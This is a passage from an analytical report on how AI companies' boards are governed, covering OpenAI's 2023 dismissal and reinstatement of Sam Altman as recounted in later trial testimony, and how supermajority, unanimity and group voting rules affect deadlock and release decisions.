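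### Does it help to have no constituency?

Critics think that members appointed for the public interest will depend on whoever picked them. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees still consult the company about new ones. Mansbridge's account of representation suggests that careful selection can replace monitoring. Trustees whom the founders help pick will probably share the founders' aims without being given orders, even though they are supposed to act for the public.

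Frazier accepts part of this. He called the trust "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and said that the founders' involvement could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The outcome depends on whether the founders themselves keep to the mission. If they do, trustees who think like them will be useful allies against impatient investors. But the public needs the trustees most if the founders change their minds, and trustees chosen for agreeing with the founders may be slow to notice the change.

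Defenders reply that people with no financial stake and no constituency can judge each case freely, because they need not worry about re-election or about investors who want their money back. The laboratory evidence gives this some support, since negotiators whose clients could not reward or punish them were willing to settle for a little less.

Evidence from pension boards suggests that having no constituency to satisfy is not enough. Appointed members of the general public had none, but boards that included them did no better. Officials did not share in the funds' profits either, but voters, donors and local businesses could still affect their careers. Members with no stake may also have little reason to work hard. Washington state paid members of its pension investment board who were not public employees $50 a day, and Andonov and colleagues suggest that such low pay gives people little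 incentive to look for the best investments.

So who can help or harm these members later matters more than whether they own shares today. The trustees seem less exposed to this influence than most of the pension officials, because they have established careers elsewhere and do not need campaign donations. But Cuéllar's move shows that the company can still offer them something.

The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware watch OpenAI's committee from outside. They obtained the promises that protect its independence, and they can press the company to keep them. This gives the public very indirect representation, which could weaken if the attorneys general agreed to change the terms. Fortune quotes one critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public and the company then asked for such a change.

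## Was OpenAI's 2023 board crisis a conflict between represented groups?

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. None of the directors represented a constituency, so this was not a conflict between represented groups. The evidence suggests that the four dismissed Altman mainly because they no longer trusted what he told them. Employees and investors, who had no board seats, then pressured the board into reversing the decision.

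Much of this evidence comes from a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Several former directors and executives testified in depositions or at the trial in spring 2026.

### The six directors

No outside group elected OpenAI's directors. The nonprofit's board filled its own vacancies, as the OpenAI Foundation's board does today.

| Director | Job in November 2023 | Route to the board | Link to a group |
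|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Founder | Management |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Founder | Management |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Founder | Research staff, who did not elect him |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Outside director since 2018 | None |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Outside director since 2018 | None |
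| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University think tank | Outside director since 2021 | None |

In announcing the dismissal, the board described D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as independent and said that the independent directors held no equity in the company (OpenAI, 2023).

One of OpenAI's lawyers hinted that Toner had loyalties outside OpenAI. In an October 2025 deposition, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. The lawyer then established that Holden Karnofsky, whom Sutskever also linked to Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These connections may have affected Toner's view of Anthropic, but they did not give Open Philanthropy or Anthropic the power to instruct or remove her.

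Shivon Zilis, who served on the board from 2020 to 2023 and is the mother of four of Musk's children, came closer to representing somebody. She testified that part of her role at OpenAI was to "facilitate communication for the greater good" between Musk and the other founders, Mint reports. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Gold, 2026), she kept it secret that Musk was the father of the twins she had while on the board. Brockman testified that he found out from public reporting (Lopatto, 2026). At least until then, her colleagues could not take the relationship into account, as they could have with a director who openly represented an investor. She left in early 2023, as Musk's plans for a rival AI company became known.

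OpenAI once considered a board with designated seats. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a 2017 plan for a for-profit subsidiary with a 12-member board. Musk would have owned most of the subsidiary and appointed four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports an email from the trial in which Zilis wrote that Brockman and Sutskever refused to let Musk or anyone else control OpenAI.

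### From ChatGPT's launch to the vote

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board in advance. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him. Zilis recalled that the "entire board" had objected.

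Early in 2023 the board had nine members. Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd left that year, and according to press accounts the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. With only six directors left, a majority to dismiss Altman required four votes instead of five.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it did not seem feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures therefore mattered a great deal, even though the directors left for unrelated reasons.

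In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and he supported the idea at least once. Within weeks, he was working with her to remove Altman.

Sutskever had meanwhile told the three independent directors about his concerns with Altman, and they asked him for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

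Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people involved. For example, the memo said Altman had lost an earlier job at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after talking to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever said in his deposition that it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the people named in the memo, and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

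Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They needed all four signatures for a majority. Brockman testified that he lost his board seat in an eight-minute call in which nobody gave him a reason. He resigned from the company soon afterwards.

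The four had deliberated about Altman among themselves for some time, but the two directors most likely to disagree did not know about it.

### How Altman came back

The board said in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave few details, and the company's executives asked for more.

According to Sutskever, the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, which they said would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that a collapse would be consistent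 with it.

On Sunday, 19 November, the board decided not to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. When Altman texted Murati at about 2:30 the next morning to ask whether things were going well or badly, she answered "directionally very bad."

That Monday, employees sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign. They also wanted Altman and Brockman back, and two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Otherwise, they said, they might all move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

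InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the employees' letter complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. Murati was the first to sign the letter, though she had supplied much of that evidence herself.

Sutskever signed too. He testified that he wanted to stop the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

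The board agreed to reinstate Altman on 21 November. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor announced a new board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

### Insiders against outsiders

Altman's dismissal needed the vote of at least one of the three directors who worked at OpenAI, because the other three directors were only half the board and a tied vote would not have been enough. The board therefore did not divide strictly between directors who worked at OpenAI and directors who did not.

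The faultline measure Fau also shows that the board had a strong faultline but the vote did not follow it. Fau is 0.76 for this board when calculated from gender and whether each director worked at OpenAI. The strongest split is between the three insiders, all men, and the three outsiders, two of them women. The vote instead put Altman and Brockman on one side and everyone else on the other, a split that accounts for only 0.38 of the variation.

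The alliances were also not what one would expect from two settled camps. The outsiders depended on insiders for their case. Toner testified that what Sutskever and Murati told the board had materially advanced its own concerns. A few weeks before the vote, Sutskever had been talking to Altman about removing Toner.

The board had split into factions by the end, but they formed around Altman's conduct and had little to do with who had chosen each director. Sutskever counted directors by how friendly they were with Altman, and he acted when the numbers changed. The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman also hid their discussions from the two they expected to object. The factions did not last long. Sutskever changed sides within three days, and D'Angelo stayed on the board to oversee Altman after voting to dismiss him.

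### Was it about safety?

Many people assumed at the time that cautious directors had dismissed a chief executive who wanted to build AI too quickly. Toner's paper, her remark about the company's destruction and the talks with Anthropic all fit this explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had warned that Altman paid too little attention to AI's risks. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at every kind of task.

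The outside review by the law firm WilmerHale came to a different conclusion. According to OpenAI's published summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Murati testified that her own complaints were about management, not AI safety, as the Croatian site tportal reports.

But the two explanations overlap. Toner and McCauley testified that Altman had told them a new model had passed a safety review when it had not. A director would probably object to both the missing review and the false report. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has more reason to worry about a chief executive who misreports safety checks. McCauley made roughly this point when she said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the safety stakes "were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra.

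The evidence about such reviews is also rather unclear. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one, which is different from falsely saying that a model had passed. Sutskever's memo included an allegation about the same model, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether it had gone through OpenAI's internal review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

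The directors' views on safety therefore probably affected how seriously they took their distrust of Altman. There is much less evidence that they fired him over a disagreement about a particular release.

### Lost trust

WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so they saw far more evidence than outsiders have.

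The testimony mostly supports them. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley recalled "many, many smaller interactions" that made her doubt him. Zilis, who had left the board months before the vote, had complaints about ChatGPT and about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men had disclosed their stakes, but she thought the deal would be a large bet on an unproven technology. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things.

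Altman disagreed. He told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. However, he had written in a blog post shortly before the trial that he was not proud of his habit of avoiding conflict, which he said had greatly harmed OpenAI.

The witnesses who criticised Altman disagreed about what the board should have done. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to 97.9 WEVE. But Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board to justify its decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner found Murati "remarkably passive" after the dismissal, and said she was waiting to see how events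 would turn out without realising her own influence over them. Toner thought Murati could have made the decision legitimate by telling her team what she had told the board.

Both women could be telling the truth. Murati may have wanted the board to know about her problems with Altman without wanting it to dismiss him. Before they voted, the directors could have asked her whether she wanted him dismissed, but it is unclear whether they did.

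Accounts of how the board made its decision also conflict. In its announcement, the board said it had followed "a deliberative review process". Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the board had acted quickly, without telling important stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. But it concluded that the announcement had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. It also concluded that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it to.

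WilmerHale's findings deserve a fair amount of weight, with some reservations. OpenAI never published the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), and Zilis complained at the trial that the public had not learned what really happened. The lawyers reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Taylor had also exchanged texts with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the weekend after the dismissal, according to Askhoma's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he felt too far removed from the review to judge it.

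The witnesses had interests too. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. It is therefore significant that Murati and Sutskever still stood by their criticisms of Altman, even though both ended up supporting his return.

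In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was about timing, so the trial did not settle whether Altman was honest with the board or whether the board was wrong to dismiss him.

Lost trust best explains the dismissal. The board had severe relationship conflict, although none of its members represented investors or employees.

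### The groups without a seat

By the time the board agreed to take Altman back, nearly all the employees were threatening to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Most of the directors still distrusted him, as far as anyone can tell, so lost trust does not explain the reversal.

Each threat made the other stronger, because Microsoft could hardly have rebuilt OpenAI without its researchers, and most of the researchers could not have continued their work together without Microsoft's jobs and computers. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. None of these groups could elect or remove a director, but together they could leave the board in charge of a company with almost no staff.

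Groups without board seats can take a conflict outside the boardroom, where it may be harder to settle. OpenAI's employees had nothing like a German works council in which to pursue a dispute. They learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only when it was final, and their first formal contribution was an ultimatum.

Despite its 747 signatures, the letter is weaker evidence of what employees wanted than it seems. According to a report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

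Managers also played a large part in the campaign. The letter repeated the leadership team's proposal that the directors resign, and Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Employees also had money at stake. Local News Matters reports that Joshua Achiam, a long-serving researcher, told the court his equity had been worth more than $10 million.

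The employees asked for additional independent directors rather than a director to represent them, although they had just accused the existing independent directors of incompetence. When OpenAI reorganised its board, it gave Microsoft an observer seat and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff.

### Would investor or employee directors have changed the outcome?

An employee director might have warned the board how the staff would react. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever was the chief scientist and had worked there since the beginning, yet he testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so being an insider was evidently not enough to predict their reaction. Someone who had campaigned for employees' votes might have predicted it better. Similarly, an investor's director could have warned the others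 that Microsoft would intervene.

This argument has two problems. First, the four directors kept the matter from Altman and Brockman, and they might well have kept it from an employee or investor director too. Even if they had included one, that director could not have asked employees or Microsoft for their views without revealing the plan. Second, the board could have sought a warning without adding seats, for example by asking a few senior executives in confidence what would happen.

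Extra directors might also have voted against the dismissal. If the board had included one employee director who opposed it, the four votes in favor would still have been a majority of seven. If an investor's director had also opposed it, the vote would have tied four to four, and Altman would have stayed.

Whether that would have been better depends on whether the four directors were right about Altman. A board that distrusts its chief executive but cannot dismiss him might negotiate better reporting and closer supervision, or it might continue to learn about major releases from Twitter. An employee director might not have supported Altman, since the most damaging evidence against him came from people who worked for him.

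OpenAI's crisis shows that a board can have a disastrous quarrel without any stakeholder representatives on it. It also shows that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive may have little effect if employees refuse to accept the decision. But a single case cannot show how often boards without representatives break down, or whether different directors would have avoided this crisis. OpenAI's circumstances were also unusual, since few companies have a partner willing to hire their entire staff within days.

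OpenAI has since adopted a special threshold for dismissing its chief executive. The four directors of 2023 already had two thirds of the votes.

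## Which voting rules reduce deadlock and factional voting?

OpenAI requires a supermajority of its board to dismiss the chief executive. A supermajority rule stops a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else, but it also lets a small group of directors block what most of the board wants. For most decisions, a simple majority after a proper discussion is probably best. A higher threshold makes sense mainly when it is safe for the board not to act.

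### Who can pass a motion and who can block it

If a motion needs *k* votes on a board of *n* members, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. Suppose a board has 20 directors, ten representing employees and ten representing investors, and all of them vote.

| Rule | Fewest votes that can pass a motion | Fewest votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 |
| Simple majority, with a casting vote for the chair | 10, including the chair | 10, including the chair |
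| Two thirds | 14 | 7 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 1 |
| Simple majority in each group | 12, six from each group | 5 from one group |
| Two thirds in each group | 14, seven from each group | 4 from one group |

A motion can pass with 14 of the 20 votes under either two-thirds rule, but the group rule requires seven votes from the investors' directors and seven from the employees' directors. If all ten investors' directors and six of the ten employees' directors support a motion, it has 16 votes but fails under the group rule because four employees' directors oppose it.

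Under a simple majority rule, a proposer with 11 safe votes on a 20-member board doesn't need to persuade anyone else. If the board is split into two equal groups, each side needs one vote from the other, so both have a reason to listen to the least partisan members.

A casting vote prevents ties, but it also favours whichever side picks the chair, as it does for shareholders on German supervisory boards.

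With a two-thirds rule, neither group of ten can win alone, so proposers have to seek support from both. This should reduce voting along group lines, for much the same reason that start-ups give an independent director the deciding vote. But seven members can block a good proposal until they get something unrelated in return.

Requiring a separate majority in each group gives each group the strongest protection, but it also permanently labels every director as a member of one group. An employees' director who agrees with the investors adds nothing to the investors' count, so voting with another group matters less. If the rule requires two-thirds of each group, four hardliners in one group can block any decision. That is worrying because representatives in laboratory experiments readily followed a hawkish minority.

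### What happens if nothing passes

Supermajority rules protect the status quo, so their effect depends on what the status quo is. If a board of nine needs six votes to delay a scheduled release, four directors can make sure the release happens. If the board instead needs six votes to approve the release, four directors can stop it.

The same choice would make a large difference at Anthropic. Under a simple majority rule, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four directors on the seven-member board must all vote together to delay a model. If a release needed five votes, any three directors could block it, so the trust's directors could do so even if one of them disagreed. But the three directors elected by stockholders could also block a release, perhaps to win a concession on something else.

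A high threshold is therefore easier to defend for charter changes, where waiting a few months usually does little harm, than for emergencies. If a released model turned out to have a dangerous flaw and withdrawing it required six of nine votes, the model might stay in use even though five directors wanted it withdrawn.

### When directors reject changes they like

A board is normally deadlocked because a minority can block what the majority wants. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2019) describes a model in which directors vote down a change that every one of them considers an improvement, even though they decide by simple majority and nobody has a veto.

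Suppose three directors represent employees, investors and founders, and each prefers a different type of chief executive. The current chief executive is weak, and all three agree that a new candidate, who is not any director's preferred type, would run the company much better. But next year the employees' director might find a candidate of his own type, and the other two will support that person only if he is better than whoever has the job, so a weak chief executive will be easier to replace than a good one. Each director can reason this way, so all three vote to keep the current one.

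In the model, a chief executive's value to the company, *v*, lies between 0 and 1. A director gets an extra private benefit, *b*, from a chief executive of their preferred type. The probability that next year's candidate will be of that type is *p*, and δ measures how much the director cares about next year compared with this year. If neither of this year's options is the director's type, having a chief executive of value *v* now is worth

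*v* + δ[(1 + *v*²)/2 + (1 − *v*)*pb*].

The first term is this year's value. Next year the board will choose the better of the current chief executive and a new candidate. The new candidate's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected value of the board's choice is (1 + *v*²)/2. The last part is the director's chance of getting their own type, which shrinks as *v* rises because a new candidate has to beat the current chief executive.

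Comparing this sum for a current chief executive of value *v*₀ and a better candidate of value *v*₁ shows that directors reject the better candidate when

*pb* ≥ 1/δ + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2.

For example, suppose the current chief executive is worth 0.2 and the candidate 0.6, with *p* = 0.3, *b* = 4 and δ = 2. Keeping the current chief executive is worth 3.16 to each director and appointing the candidate is worth 2.92, so the board keeps the current chief executive even though the candidate is better. If directors care much less about next year, with δ = 0.5, the values become 0.94 and 1.18, and the board appoints the candidate.

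Donaldson and colleagues conclude that long terms can make deadlock worse, because directors who expect to stay have more to gain from waiting. Giving directors some say over future appointments can help, since a director who expects allies to join the board has less reason to keep a weak chief executive. A board where most members share the same bias avoids this kind of deadlock, but it acts on that bias at everyone else's expense. In the model, shareholders are better off with a mixed board if directors' biases are small and with a like-minded board if those biases are large.

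The same motive can make directors replace a good chief executive with a worse one. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that supermajority rules might be useful because they make such changes harder, so low thresholds may not always be better in their model.

This result requires very strong biases, however. In the example, the directors would appoint the better candidate if *b* were below 3, so getting their own type has to be worth at least three times as much to them as the whole difference between the worst and the best possible chief executive. Directors in the basic model can also only vote, whereas real ones could agree to appoint the candidate now and review her performance in two years.

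Uber may be a real example. It went months without a chief executive in 2017, although everyone seemed to agree that any chief executive would be better than none, according to Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*. One leading candidate, Meg Whitman, withdrew because the board was too divided. Donaldson and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report that some people thought Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, wanted a weak successor so that he could return. This fits the model, but the board could also have deadlocked because directors simply disagreed about the candidates.

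Some kind of deadlock is fairly common on boards. In a 2014 survey that Donaldson and colleagues cite, 67% of directors said theirs had been unable to decide some issues, and 30% had seen a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Those figures do not show how many directors were holding out for a better position later.

Vetoes can also lead directors to oppose policies they think are sensible. Donaldson and colleagues contrast their work with a 2016 model by Dziuda and Loeper, in which voters who can block change try to lock in a favourable status quo. Suppose founders' directors think a two-month pause is sensible, but the board needs a two-thirds majority both to start a pause and to end it. They may oppose the pause because four of the nine directors could then keep it going indefinitely. The board could avoid this with a pause that ends automatically unless six directors vote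 to extend it.

### Why unanimity can lead to worse decisions

Requiring a unanimous vote to approve something risky can make a mistaken approval more likely, even though it seems the most cautious rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this can happen on juries when voters consider what their colleagues' votes imply. The argument also applies to a board deciding whether to release an AI model.

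Suppose five directors must all agree to release a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each director has seen different test results, which point to the right answer 80% of the time, and they vote without sharing them. One director has seen worrying results. Her vote matters only if the other four vote for release, because otherwise the motion fails anyway. If those four vote according to their results, then four sets of results look good and only hers looks bad. The odds that the model is safe would then be 64 to 1, so she votes for release.

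Every director with worrying results can reason like this, and if they all did, their votes would carry no information. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the stable outcome is for directors with worrying results to vote for release about 56% of the time. The table shows how often the board then makes the wrong decision, and what changes if the directors consider releasing a dangerous model nine times as bad as blocking a safe one.

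| Rule and directors' priorities | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, mistakes equally bad | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity, mistakes equally bad | 11.1% | 37.2% |
| Simple majority, dangerous release nine times as bad | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Unanimity, dangerous release nine times as bad | 0.5% | 59.3% |

When releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally bad, unanimity leads to more of both mistakes than a simple majority, even though it is supposed to prevent dangerous releases. When a dangerous release is much worse, unanimity prevents nearly all of them but also blocks most safe models, so a simple majority is still slightly better by the directors' own priorities. People who think a dangerous release could be hundreds of times worse than a delay would give much more weight to the 0.5%.

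Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that as a jury grows, its chance of a mistake falls towards zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

But juries and boards talk before they vote. If the director with worrying results described them, nobody would have to guess. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) asked when committee members would be willing to share such information.

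Suppose the directors voting on a release differ in how much risk they accept and are unsure of one another's limits. Under unanimity, the most cautious director effectively decides whether the release goes ahead. A director who accepts more risk knows she wants to push him toward release, so she has a reason to withhold a worrying result. Under a simple majority, she can't be sure whether the deciding director is more or less cautious than she is. If he is less cautious, withholding the result might lead to a release that even she would consider reckless, so she has more reason to share it.

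Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that complete candour is possible under a unanimity rule only if everyone knows that all the members want the same thing. Directors who represent different constituencies can hardly assume that. Simple majority rule does not guarantee complete candour either, but it makes such candour possible in some cases where unanimity does not.

### What changes when people talk first

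Goeree and Yariv tested these ideas in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Participants had to decide as a group which of two jars they were facing, and each had a private clue. In some groups everyone earned money for the right answer, while in others some participants had a reason to prefer one answer even if it was wrong. The groups decided by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity, and some could exchange messages before voting.

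When participants could not exchange messages, the voting rules produced clearly different results, roughly as the theory predicts. When they could, the differences shrank considerably and groups made better decisions under every rule. Most participants wrote to the whole group rather than to selected members, and they generally told the truth about their clues, even though some could have gained by lying.

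These results suggest that a board should worry more about whether directors share what they know than about whether the threshold is a half or two thirds. They also suggest that people are more honest than Austen-Smith and Feddersen assumed. But the participants had no constituents, and the clues were simple. An employees' director who reveals that a team skipped its safety tests may have to face that team the next day. She may also have only a suspicion that the tests were badly designed, rather than a short, clear fact to share.

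Discussion also doesn't change how many votes it takes to block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, a minority that cares more about jobs can still block a delay after everyone has shared the test results. Discussion can settle disagreements about facts, but the board still needs a voting rule to settle other disagreements.

### Two organisations that vote by group

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, has a board with 20 voting seats in two groups of ten. One group has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The other has seven seats for developing countries and three for non-governmental organisations and people affected by the diseases.

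The board first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, any voting member can call for a vote, and a motion needs support from two thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of a group attend, a motion needs seven of their votes, so four members can block it. If two are absent, it needs six of the remaining eight votes and three members can block it, so absences can help a group's hardliners.

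The rule prevents donors and recipient countries from imposing decisions on each other, but it also makes it easy for a vote to fail. In November 2006 the board met in Guatemala to choose a new executive director, could not agree, and had to reopen the search. It appointed Michel Kazatchkine the following February. The group rule probably contributed, although a board with several strong candidates might also have had trouble reaching an ordinary two-thirds majority. The delay was expensive but tolerable because the previous director was still available, whereas a company in a crisis might not be able to wait three months.

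The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into three chambers that represent environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes in the general assembly, however many members it has, so timber companies cannot gain votes by signing up more companies. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the "North") together have half the votes, and members from poorer countries (the "South") have the other half.

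A motion has to win a majority in every chamber, so half the votes in one chamber, or a sixth of all the votes, are enough to defeat it. If all the Northern members of the economic chamber oppose a stricter rule on logging, they can stop it even if everyone else supports it.

A count of defeated motions would understate how often one chamber blocks a proposal, because members have good reason to rewrite or drop proposals that a chamber is sure to reject. Some of these changes are useful compromises, but others may remove the part that mattered. The organisation also needs all three groups to stay involved, since a certificate that environmental groups had abandoned would be worth little to timber companies. An AI developer similarly depends on its staff and investors, but the public cannot threaten to leave.

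A group can also have the final say on one subject instead of a veto over everything. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors authority over the company's social mission and "brand integrity", and kept control of finances and operations. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the two sides settled their conflicts in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

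The licence was a commercial contract as well as a social question, so each side could claim that the decision was its own. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. (Jesse Fried, one of the paper's two authors, was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.)

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has similar authority over safety, but the boundaries of that authority are somewhat clearer. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee decides. That should make it harder for the company to claim that a delay is a commercial matter.

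### OpenAI's two-thirds rule

Since October 2025, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item, bases this on documents that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit. It reports that David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, thought Sam Altman would need only two directors besides himself to keep his job.

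Three directors appear to be enough to block Altman's dismissal. In May 2026 the company had eight directors, seven of whom could vote on the question, and a two-thirds majority of seven requires five votes. Two allies would be enough only if Altman could also vote and the threshold applied to all eight directors.

The rule may also protect Altman less than it seems to. Under a simple majority of the full board, with Altman voting for himself, his opponents would need five of eight votes, the same number they need under the new rule. The new rule makes dismissal harder only if Altman would otherwise have stayed out of the vote, in which case four of seven votes would have been enough.

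The rule would have helped the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. All three non-employee directors voted against him, and under the rule any two would have been enough, without Ilya Sutskever's vote. The rule would not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave.

A director whom the staff elected from among themselves would be an employee, and so presumably could not vote on the chief executive's future, although someone from outside the company, such as a union official, could. The exclusion makes sense for executives who report to Altman, but it would also apply to directors whom the staff had chosen partly to hold him to account.

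The OpenAI Foundation could avoid the two-thirds threshold by replacing directors. If four of the company's seven directors wanted to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace one of the other three with someone who agreed with them, giving them the five votes they need. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of its board add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If a simple majority can also decide how the Foundation uses its power over the company's board, the two-thirds rule protects Altman only while he has enough support at the Foundation to block that majority. He may have strong support there, since most of the Foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board.

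Stockholders have a weaker way to change the board. Not For Private Gain reports that a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove company directors, but stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or two people on a board of eight. When the structure began, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, so they could block a removal together but not alone. If only the Foundation objected, a removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. The Foundation would choose any replacement, so investors could remove a director for putting safety first but could not choose the successor.

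### The threshold for removing Anthropic's trust

Anthropic planned from the start to let a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to a 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the required majority would grow over time because the company would need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter that Anthropic had before it listed its shares, which is the source of the widely reported 85% figure. The charter offered two ways to approve an amendment that changed the trust's powers. From November 2025, one required 85% of the stockholders' votes, excluding the trust's own share. The other required separate approval from three groups: 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred stock (held by early investors), and 75% of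 the other voting preferred stock. Before then, the thresholds were 75% of all votes or a majority in each group.

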